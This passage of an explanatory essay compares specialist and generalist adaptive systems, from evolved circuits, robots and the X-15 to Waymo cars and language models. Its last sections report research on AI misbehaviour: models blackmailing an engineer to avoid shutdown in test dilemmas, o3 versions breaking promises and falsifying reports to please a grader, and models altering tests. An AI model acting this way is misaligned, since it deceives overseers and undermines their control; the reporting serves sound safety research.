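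The circuit works only in a narrow temperature range largely because it lacks information that a clock keeping steady time in heat and cold would supply. Ordinary digital design relies on clocks, and on rules that make each component settle before other components use its output, so that one design works on every chip of the same type. Following those rules takes extra components. Thompson argued that the evolved circuit needed much less silicon than a human designer's would, but he did not build a conventional circuit for comparison.

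The circuit also depended on its place on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different corner, the design that had been best scored about 7% lower. Another design in the same population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the population had a perfect circuit again. At 50 designs per generation and five seconds each, that took about seven hours of testing, compared with two weeks or more for the original evolution. When Thompson moved the new population back to the first corner, the same thing happened. The population was therefore more general than any of its members, like Levins's mixtures of specialists.

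Other evolved circuits had the same weakness. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reports that the frequencies of its evolved oscillators varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another.

### Evolving for several chips at once

To remedy this, Thompson proposed making the test conditions as varied as the working conditions. The 1997 plan was to score each design on about ten chips from different batches, kept at different temperatures. Because the chips would run in parallel, a generation would take no longer than before. The follow-up, *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998), continued evolution from the first experiment's final population, now using five chips at the limits of the temperatures, supply voltages and other conditions that the circuit should tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four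 out of five cases.

The added breadth therefore required five chips instead of one, plus a further round of evolution. The original circuit separated the two tones perfectly in its original conditions, so a robust circuit could at best equal it there. Any lasting penalty for robustness would have to be extra components or a less than perfect score.

A circuit that evolves further under new conditions can get worse under its original ones if evolution no longer tests it there. Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved a simulated logic gate for 27 °C, according to Tech Briefs. Its response deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C, and further evolution at that temperature restored it almost completely. In related experiments on real circuits, 200 generations at extreme temperatures restored the lost functions, but the circuits often performed worse afterwards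 in standard conditions, where they had worked perfectly. The racing drone that trained on four tracks in turn similarly lost its skill on the earlier ones.

Engineers can also use several specialized circuits instead of one generalist. NASA's *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* (EHW means evolvable hardware) proposes covering a very wide temperature range with several circuits, each evolved for a small part of it. This is gain scheduling again, and it requires a thermometer and somewhere to store the circuits.

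### How much noise a simulator should have

Testing every candidate on real hardware is slow, and a bad candidate can break a robot. Most researchers therefore evolve or train controllers in simulation and then transfer them to real robots. The reality gap is the performance a controller loses in the transfer. Simulators are never exact, and a search that rewards only the simulated score will favour controllers that exploit the errors.

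A common precaution is to add random noise to the simulated sensors and motors. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how much noise is best. They built a simulator of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than 6 centimetres across, from careful measurements of the real one. In the simulator, they evolved small neural networks either to avoid obstacles or to drive towards a lamp, with no noise, as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, or twice as much. Five runs for each combination of task and noise level gave them 30 controllers to load onto the robot.

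The researchers scored each controller out of ten for the quality of its behaviour in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. The averages were:

| Task | Simulated noise | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | None | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Avoiding obstacles | As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Avoiding obstacles | Double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
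| Driving to the lamp | None | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Driving to the lamp | As measured | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Driving to the lamp | Double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise scored best in every column. But each average covers only five controllers, and the researchers judged their own work by eye. A good match also doesn't mean the robot performed well. One controller that drove to the lamp scored ten for match but only five for quality, because the real robot accurately reproduced a mediocre behaviour.

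The amount of noise during evolution matters. One controller that evolved without noise drove laps of the arena in simulation, turning exactly 90 degrees at each corner. Real turns are never exact, so the real robot drifted off its route and ran into obstacles on the side where its network could not sense them.

The other failure came from too much noise in the simulator. A controller that evolved with double noise steered towards the lamp by comparing a light sensor on each side. When the robot pointed straight at the lamp, both readings were slightly too weak to drive it forward, but the simulated noise kept pushing them over the threshold. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered from side to side, barely advanced, and sometimes backed into the rear wall.

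Doubling the noise in every trial made this controller a specialist rather than a generalist, adapted to a noisier world than the real one. Domain randomisation makes a single noise level harder to exploit.

The kind of noise in a simulator also affects how well controllers transfer. Simulators usually give each sensor independent errors, but Meeden (1998), in *Bridging The Gap Between Robot Simulations And Reality*, found that some groups of sensors have correlated errors, and that controllers transferred better when the simulator included them. Strong noise can also be useful for reasons unrelated to transfer. Seth found that it sped up the evolution of homing in a simulated Khepera and led to more complex behaviour, much as it led Carvalho and Nolfi's robots to walk instead of standing still.

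### Learning where the simulator is wrong

Adding noise to a simulation hides the simulator's errors without showing where they are. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) argue that no general method existed for choosing what to make noisy and by how much, and that the choice is especially unclear for legged robots. They instead predict which controllers the simulator models accurately, an approach they introduced in 2012.

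One experiment used a small four-legged robot whose gait depends on only two numbers. The best gait from each of ten runs covered an average of 1,294 millimetres in ten seconds in simulation but 411 millimetres on the real robot, a loss of 68%. The real distances had a standard deviation of 425 millimetres, larger than their mean, so some gaits transferred far better than others.

Because only two numbers varied, 5,500 trials on the real robot and 5,500 in the simulator were enough to map the whole range of gaits. The simulated map had four main peaks and the real map had one important peak, and their good regions overlapped around only one peak. The simulator was worst at modelling feet that slip and gaits that keep the robot off balance, because small errors grow quickly when a robot is unstable. Even so, many gaits covered more than 900 millimetres in both maps, about as far as hand-tuned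 gaits.

Nobody can run 5,500 real trials for every new robot, so Mouret and colleagues estimated the overlap from about ten. Their method works as follows:

1. An evolutionary program searches for gaits that do well on two counts: the distance covered in simulation, and a prediction of how closely the real robot will match the simulator.
2. Every 20 generations, the researchers run one gait on the real robot, choosing the one that differs most from the rest of the population.
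3. They compare the real path with the simulated one and update the prediction. Gaits that look similar in simulation get similar predictions.
4. At the end they pick the gait with the best simulated distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

The gaits found this way covered nearly the same distance in simulation and on the real robot. They did better on the real robot than gaits from all the competing methods, including evolving directly on the robot with 20 trials and refining a simulated gait with ten further real trials.

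The method sacrificed peak performance. The best possible gait in the simulator covers about 1,500 millimetres, and another gait covers about the same distance in reality, but the method found neither. The loss in the simulator is deliberate, since the search gives up distance there for a better match with reality. The loss on the real robot resulted from how the search went and not from a physical limit, at least up to that distance. The map shows that a better gait existed, and more real trials could have found it.

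Mouret and colleagues suggest using the same method to produce generalists. A small set of conditions would take the place of the simulator, and a larger set would take the place of reality. The program would learn to use controllers' behavior in the small set to predict which ones cope with the larger set.

### Transfer in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now transfer controllers for flying and walking with much smaller losses, as the drone and humanoid experiments showed. Green and colleagues' racing drone took about 3% longer to complete real laps than simulated ones on two of the tracks, and about 10% longer on the other two, which had the shortest laps. A 68% drop in a robot's walking distance and a 10% increase in a drone's lap time aren't directly comparable, but the losses have clearly shrunk.

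These successes depend partly on conditions that the researchers arranged, such as the motion-capture system that gave the racing drone its position. Some of Eschmann and colleagues' drones bobbed, probably because their velocity readings arrived late, which suggests that a simulator can model flight well and still get a sensor's timing wrong.

### The X-15 accident

A controller that adapts while it runs can also fail in the physical world. The X-15, an American rocket plane, climbed out of most of the atmosphere and came back. Its tail surfaces had almost no effect in thin air, but small movements of them had a large effect in thick air, so no fixed strength of response suited the whole flight. The third X-15 carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which needed no measurement of speed or altitude. It increased the strength of its response until the controls began to tremble slightly,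 then held it near that point.

On 15 November 1967, Michael Adams piloted this aircraft on its 65th flight. During the climb, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the control system. The plane reached about 81 kilometres and drifted off its heading, then entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound on the way down. It recovered from the spin at about 36 kilometres but was diving upside down, and its nose began to swing up and down under the adaptive controller. The controller should have weakened its response as the air thickened, but the oscillation kept it from doing so. The swings grew until the aircraft broke up at about 19 kilometres, and Adams died.

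The accident board attributed the loss of control to a combination of distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the adaptive controller's oscillation. The MH-96 had worked on dozens of flights, including through the change from thin to thick air that it was built for. But that change had never before come during a recovery from a spin, with the tail surfaces already moving about as fast as they could.

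This sequence is known from data the plane's instruments were sending to the ground. The data can't show whether adaptation made the outcome worse, because there is no comparison flight. The other two X-15s had simpler controllers whose strength the pilot selected, and no pilot took one of them through the same spin. A fixed setting might have avoided the oscillation, or it might have left the plane uncontrollable earlier.

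### Driverless cars and their permitted range

Driverless-car companies deal with unfamiliar conditions mainly by excluding them. A car's operational design domain is the set of roads, areas, speeds, times and weather in which it may drive itself. California's Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies to state this domain when they apply for a permit. A company can then widen it in steps, as Waymo did in November 2025 when it began taking the public on freeways as well as ordinary streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

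A stated range can list roads and weather but not every combination of events. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Some of Waymo's cars stopped in the streets and at intersections, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo explained that its software treats dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but that a car sometimes sends a request to remote staff to confirm that it may go. These requests are usually rare. During the power cut, so many arrived at once that replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo also said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day.

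That figure is hard to use as a measure of performance without a count of the crossings that went badly. Nobody drove a second fleet through the same streets with software tuned for power cuts, so the incident also doesn't show how much better a specialist would have done, or how much worse it would have done on a normal evening. It does reveal a shortage of people to answer requests, which tests of single cars would miss.

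A self-driving car also usually stops when it reaches the limit of the conditions it can handle. One stopped car delays a few drivers, but when the same event pushes many cars past that limit at once, they block streets that fire engines and other traffic need.

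## Learned models outside their training conditions

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is also a controller. It takes in text and produces an answer or a command for a computer to run. In pretraining, the first stage of training, it learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of writing. Its developers then fine-tune it on example answers and train it by reinforcement learning on tasks that an automatic scorer, the grader, can mark. For such a model, a condition is a subject or a kind of situation, and a specialist is a model with extra training in one of them.

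### Narrow models and general ones

BenchFlow's *Feynman-0 Flash* (2026) describes a physics specialist that BenchFlow made by training a general model, GLM-5.3-Flash, with reinforcement learning on research tasks written by physicists. The specialist scored 7.1 on the FrontierPhysics test. Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 scored 33.3, and three other general models scored between 16.7 and 27.4.

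The specialist lost in its own field, but this doesn't measure the cost of generality, because the models had different starting points and resources. A fair test would give Fable 5.2 the same physics training and compare the retrained model with the original. Strong general models tend to be better at everything, which can hide a trade-off, just as a lizard's overall condition can.

A weaker specialist can still be worth using if it is cheap. If the scores are percentages of problems solved, Fable 5.2 solves about 4.7 times as many problems as the specialist, so the specialist would cost less per solved problem if each attempt cost less than about a fifth as much as an attempt by Fable 5.2. This only helps a user who can leave the other problems unsolved.

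Large developers also train specialists as an intermediate step towards a general model. In the method Lambert (2026) describes in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, developers train one shared model, make several copies, and train each copy further in a single field. A student model then learns from all these teachers while producing its own answers. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra were both made this way, and the robot controller π0.7 also learned partly from specialists' experience. The method suggests that fields are easier to learn separately than together, but that one network can hold much of what the specialists learned. Part of the generalist's disadvantage would then come from how it was trained.

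Specialists may also be easy to find once a general model exists. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that weight settings that do better on particular tasks lie densely around a pretrained model's weights. Its training method tests random changes to the weights and combines the predictions of several altered copies. Running several copies takes more computation than running one, so the method has some of the drawbacks of a team of specialist walkers.

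### What narrow fine-tuning does elsewhere

Extra training in one field can reduce performance in others, as it did for the racing drone and the robot arms. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues found that fine-tuning a general image model on one set of photographs made it better at classifying similar photographs, but often less reliable on sketches and other unusual pictures of the same objects. Averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning restored much of its reliability without reducing its accuracy on the photographs.

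Narrow training also affects how language models process unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations, the signals inside its network, before and after fine-tuning. The differences on the first few words of random text revealed the subject of the training. When the researchers added those differences to the activations, the model wrote text that resembled its training material. These results show a bias but not a measured loss of ability.

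Mixing ordinary text into the training material can limit the spread of a newly taught fact into unrelated conversations. Earlier researchers did this for that purpose, but Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) left the ordinary text out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* because they wanted their models to use new facts in unfamiliar tasks.

### Training a model to behave well

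Alignment training is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, for example by being honest and refusing to cause harm. Developers can't train a model on every situation, so they need what it learns to carry over to new ones. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model could sabotage research, blackmail someone or frame them for a crime. In one, the model has found out that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair.

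They gave the model Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that also reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same kind of data, in a larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
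| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last row, the user has the dilemma and the model only gives advice. These training examples are much less like the test, yet they worked as well as training on similar dilemmas and required 28 times less data. The advice-trained model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, while training directly on cases like the test barely improved the audit results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

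In these results, the more general training did not measurably increase misbehaviour in the specialist's home condition. But both models almost never misbehaved there, so the test may have missed a difference, as may also have happened with the CartPole controllers.

The advice data also differed from the test-like data in quality, because Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this rewriting, misbehaviour rose to 19%, barely below the untreated model's 22%. Training on a different kind of situation was therefore not enough by itself, and most of the improvement came from the reasons the model gave in its answers.

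One explanation is that examples of good behaviour fit more than one rule. A model that refuses to blackmail an engineer in thousands of examples could have learned "don't take the bait in stories like this" or "don't use private information to coerce people". Both rules lead to the same behaviour in the test, but only the second helps in a different situation. An explanation of why blackmail is wrong favours the second rule. Similarly, training could not distinguish between strategies that worked equally well for the robot in the zoo.

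A model's earlier training can also determine which rule it learns. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values the models were meant to have, before any alignment fine-tuning. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on the documents. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

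More varied training data also helped. Kutasov and colleagues took training conversations in which users made harmful requests, added descriptions of software tools that the model never needed, and made the background instructions more varied. Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas then fell slightly faster. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and fairness in realistic situations from health, science, education and other fields. They wanted to find out whether the good behaviour would carry over to tasks and fields outside the training.

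Researchers disagree about how far such successes extend. Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises poorly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed fixes for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Researchers already knew how to measure these problems. There is less evidence on the harder case of failures that nobody has thought to test for.

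### Why variety favours general habits

Varied training can encourage bad strategies as well as good ones. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

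The reasoning can be put in four steps:

1. Reinforcement learning makes a strategy more likely when it earns reward.
2. A trick that works in only one environment becomes more likely only when the model practises there.
3. A habit that works everywhere can become more likely whichever environment the model practises in.
4. If the budget is fixed, adding environments leaves less practice for each trick, while the general habit still benefits from all of it.

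A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that a model has 100 rounds of training, and each round makes a successful strategy 10% more likely relative to unsuccessful ones. At the start, the model uses the right trick for an environment in 1% of attempts and the general habit in 0.01%. Both always earn the reward. After training, the shares in each environment are:

| Environments sharing the 100 rounds | Local trick | General habit | Neither |
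|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 33% | 39% | 28% |
| 10 | 1% | 58% | 41% |

With one environment, the trick keeps its hundredfold advantage. With ten, each trick gets only ten rounds of practice, so its odds relative to failure rise about 2.6-fold, while the habit's rise nearly 14,000-fold. Selection for each trick is again diluted, as it is for an allele that helps in only one habitat out of ten, whereas the general habit is like an allele that helps in all ten.

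The result depends heavily on the third step. If only half of each round's effect on the habit carries over to other environments, then with ten environments the habit ends at about 2% and the trick at about 3%. A reader commenting on *Physics of RL*, a post that analyses a similar toy model, likewise argues that reward-seeking wins if it transfers between environments better than the model can learn the local skills.

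How common the habit is at the start also matters. If it begins ten times rarer in the calculation above, it needs four environments instead of two to overtake the trick. In the *Physics of RL* model, too, enough variety can make up for a rare start. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls a related pattern "rich-get-richer", because training amplifies what a model already tends to do. This gives developers a reason to shape a model's habits before reinforcement learning begins, as Kutasov and colleagues did with documents about the constitution.

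The argument applies to any useful general habit. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work also earn reward in many environments, so more varied training should spread them. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only where the grader makes mistakes. If a grader checks only whether a program passes its tests, altering the tests earns as much reward as fixing the program and may be easier.

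### Evidence that models learn to seek reward

Reward-seeking is difficult to detect because a model that tries to please its grader and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two as follows:

1. They wrote thousands of false documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described a grader that preferred one style of computer code and users or company leaders who preferred another.
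2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how far their choices followed the grader's supposed preference.

A model that ignored the grader would show no gap in the grader's favour. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please one party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time, but on three other kinds of task it failed to show that the model trained to please users favoured them over the grader.

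One study tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed much less across versions when the documents used in the test described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and company leaders, so the models had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general.

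The clearest result came from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish it only by breaking the promise. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders wanted honesty, and taught the other the opposite.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
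|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was less honest than the other version in one condition and more honest in the other. Before it saw any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% condition. It adapted its behaviour to the supposed grader, much as a gain-scheduled aircraft adapts to its speed reading. It is therefore a capable generalist as long as the grader rewards the right thing, but if the grader is wrong or absent, the model has adapted to the wrong signal. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

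Training a model in more environments may not stop it from guessing what each grader rewards. When Green and colleagues trained a drone on many tracks, a memorised path no longer worked, so the controller had to learn to fly. But a model that guesses each grader correctly would score well in every environment, so training would have nothing to correct.

The o3 experiment followed one run over time, so the later versions had more training. Højmark and colleagues did not compare a varied run with a narrow one of equal length, so the experiment doesn't test whether variety causes reward-seeking. Most of the tasks were short programming exercises. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, although the researchers found that neither this nor several other explanations they examined accounted for the change.

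They also measured two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks in a way that rewarded cheating. Both had learned to alter the tests that checked their work. When the models chose between two styles of code, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had learned something broader than those methods. A general habit can therefore come from fairly narrow training as well as from varied training.

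In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues, who had needed many attempts to make the method reliable, had warned that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the documents failed to change its behaviour. Olmo's training may also have been too different from o3's to produce reward seeking.

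### Where the biological analogy holds

Evolution and reinforcement learning both select on behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes a training loop that runs many instances of a model, carries the rewarded ones into the next round and drops the rest. Something similar happens after release, when a customer gives the next job to the instance that completed the last one. In each case, a trait spreads if it leads to success in the conditions the trainer or customer happens to provide, and an ability that is rarely useful in those conditions is only weakly selected for.

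Standard training adjusts one set of weights rather than maintaining a population, so the adjustments from every environment add up in the same network. The network therefore avoids clonal interference, the competition between useful mutations in separate lineages. It can keep an improvement from each of two environments, provided that they don't push the same weights in opposite directions. For the same reason, a single model won't divide into coexisting specialists unless an engineer copies it. Developers can also train one student model to combine what several specialists learned, which bacteria that reproduce by dividing cannot do.

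The sharpest difference between learned models and evolved organisms is that developers can make learned models larger. Tolerance-curve models assume a fixed area under the curve, but adding weights, data and computing can raise a learned model's curve everywhere at once. A general model that outscores its predecessor in every subject may therefore still face a trade-off between breadth and peak performance at its own size.

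Biologists also do better at tracking variation between replicates. Lenski kept twelve populations of *E. coli*, and they did not all lose the same abilities. *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) points out that reinforcement-learning researchers often report only average or best results, which hides how differently individual learners can turn out. The main evidence that reward-seeking grows during a full-scale training run comes from a single run of o3, and repeating such a run would be very expensive. Smaller models are cheaper to replicate, but they may not develop the same behavior.
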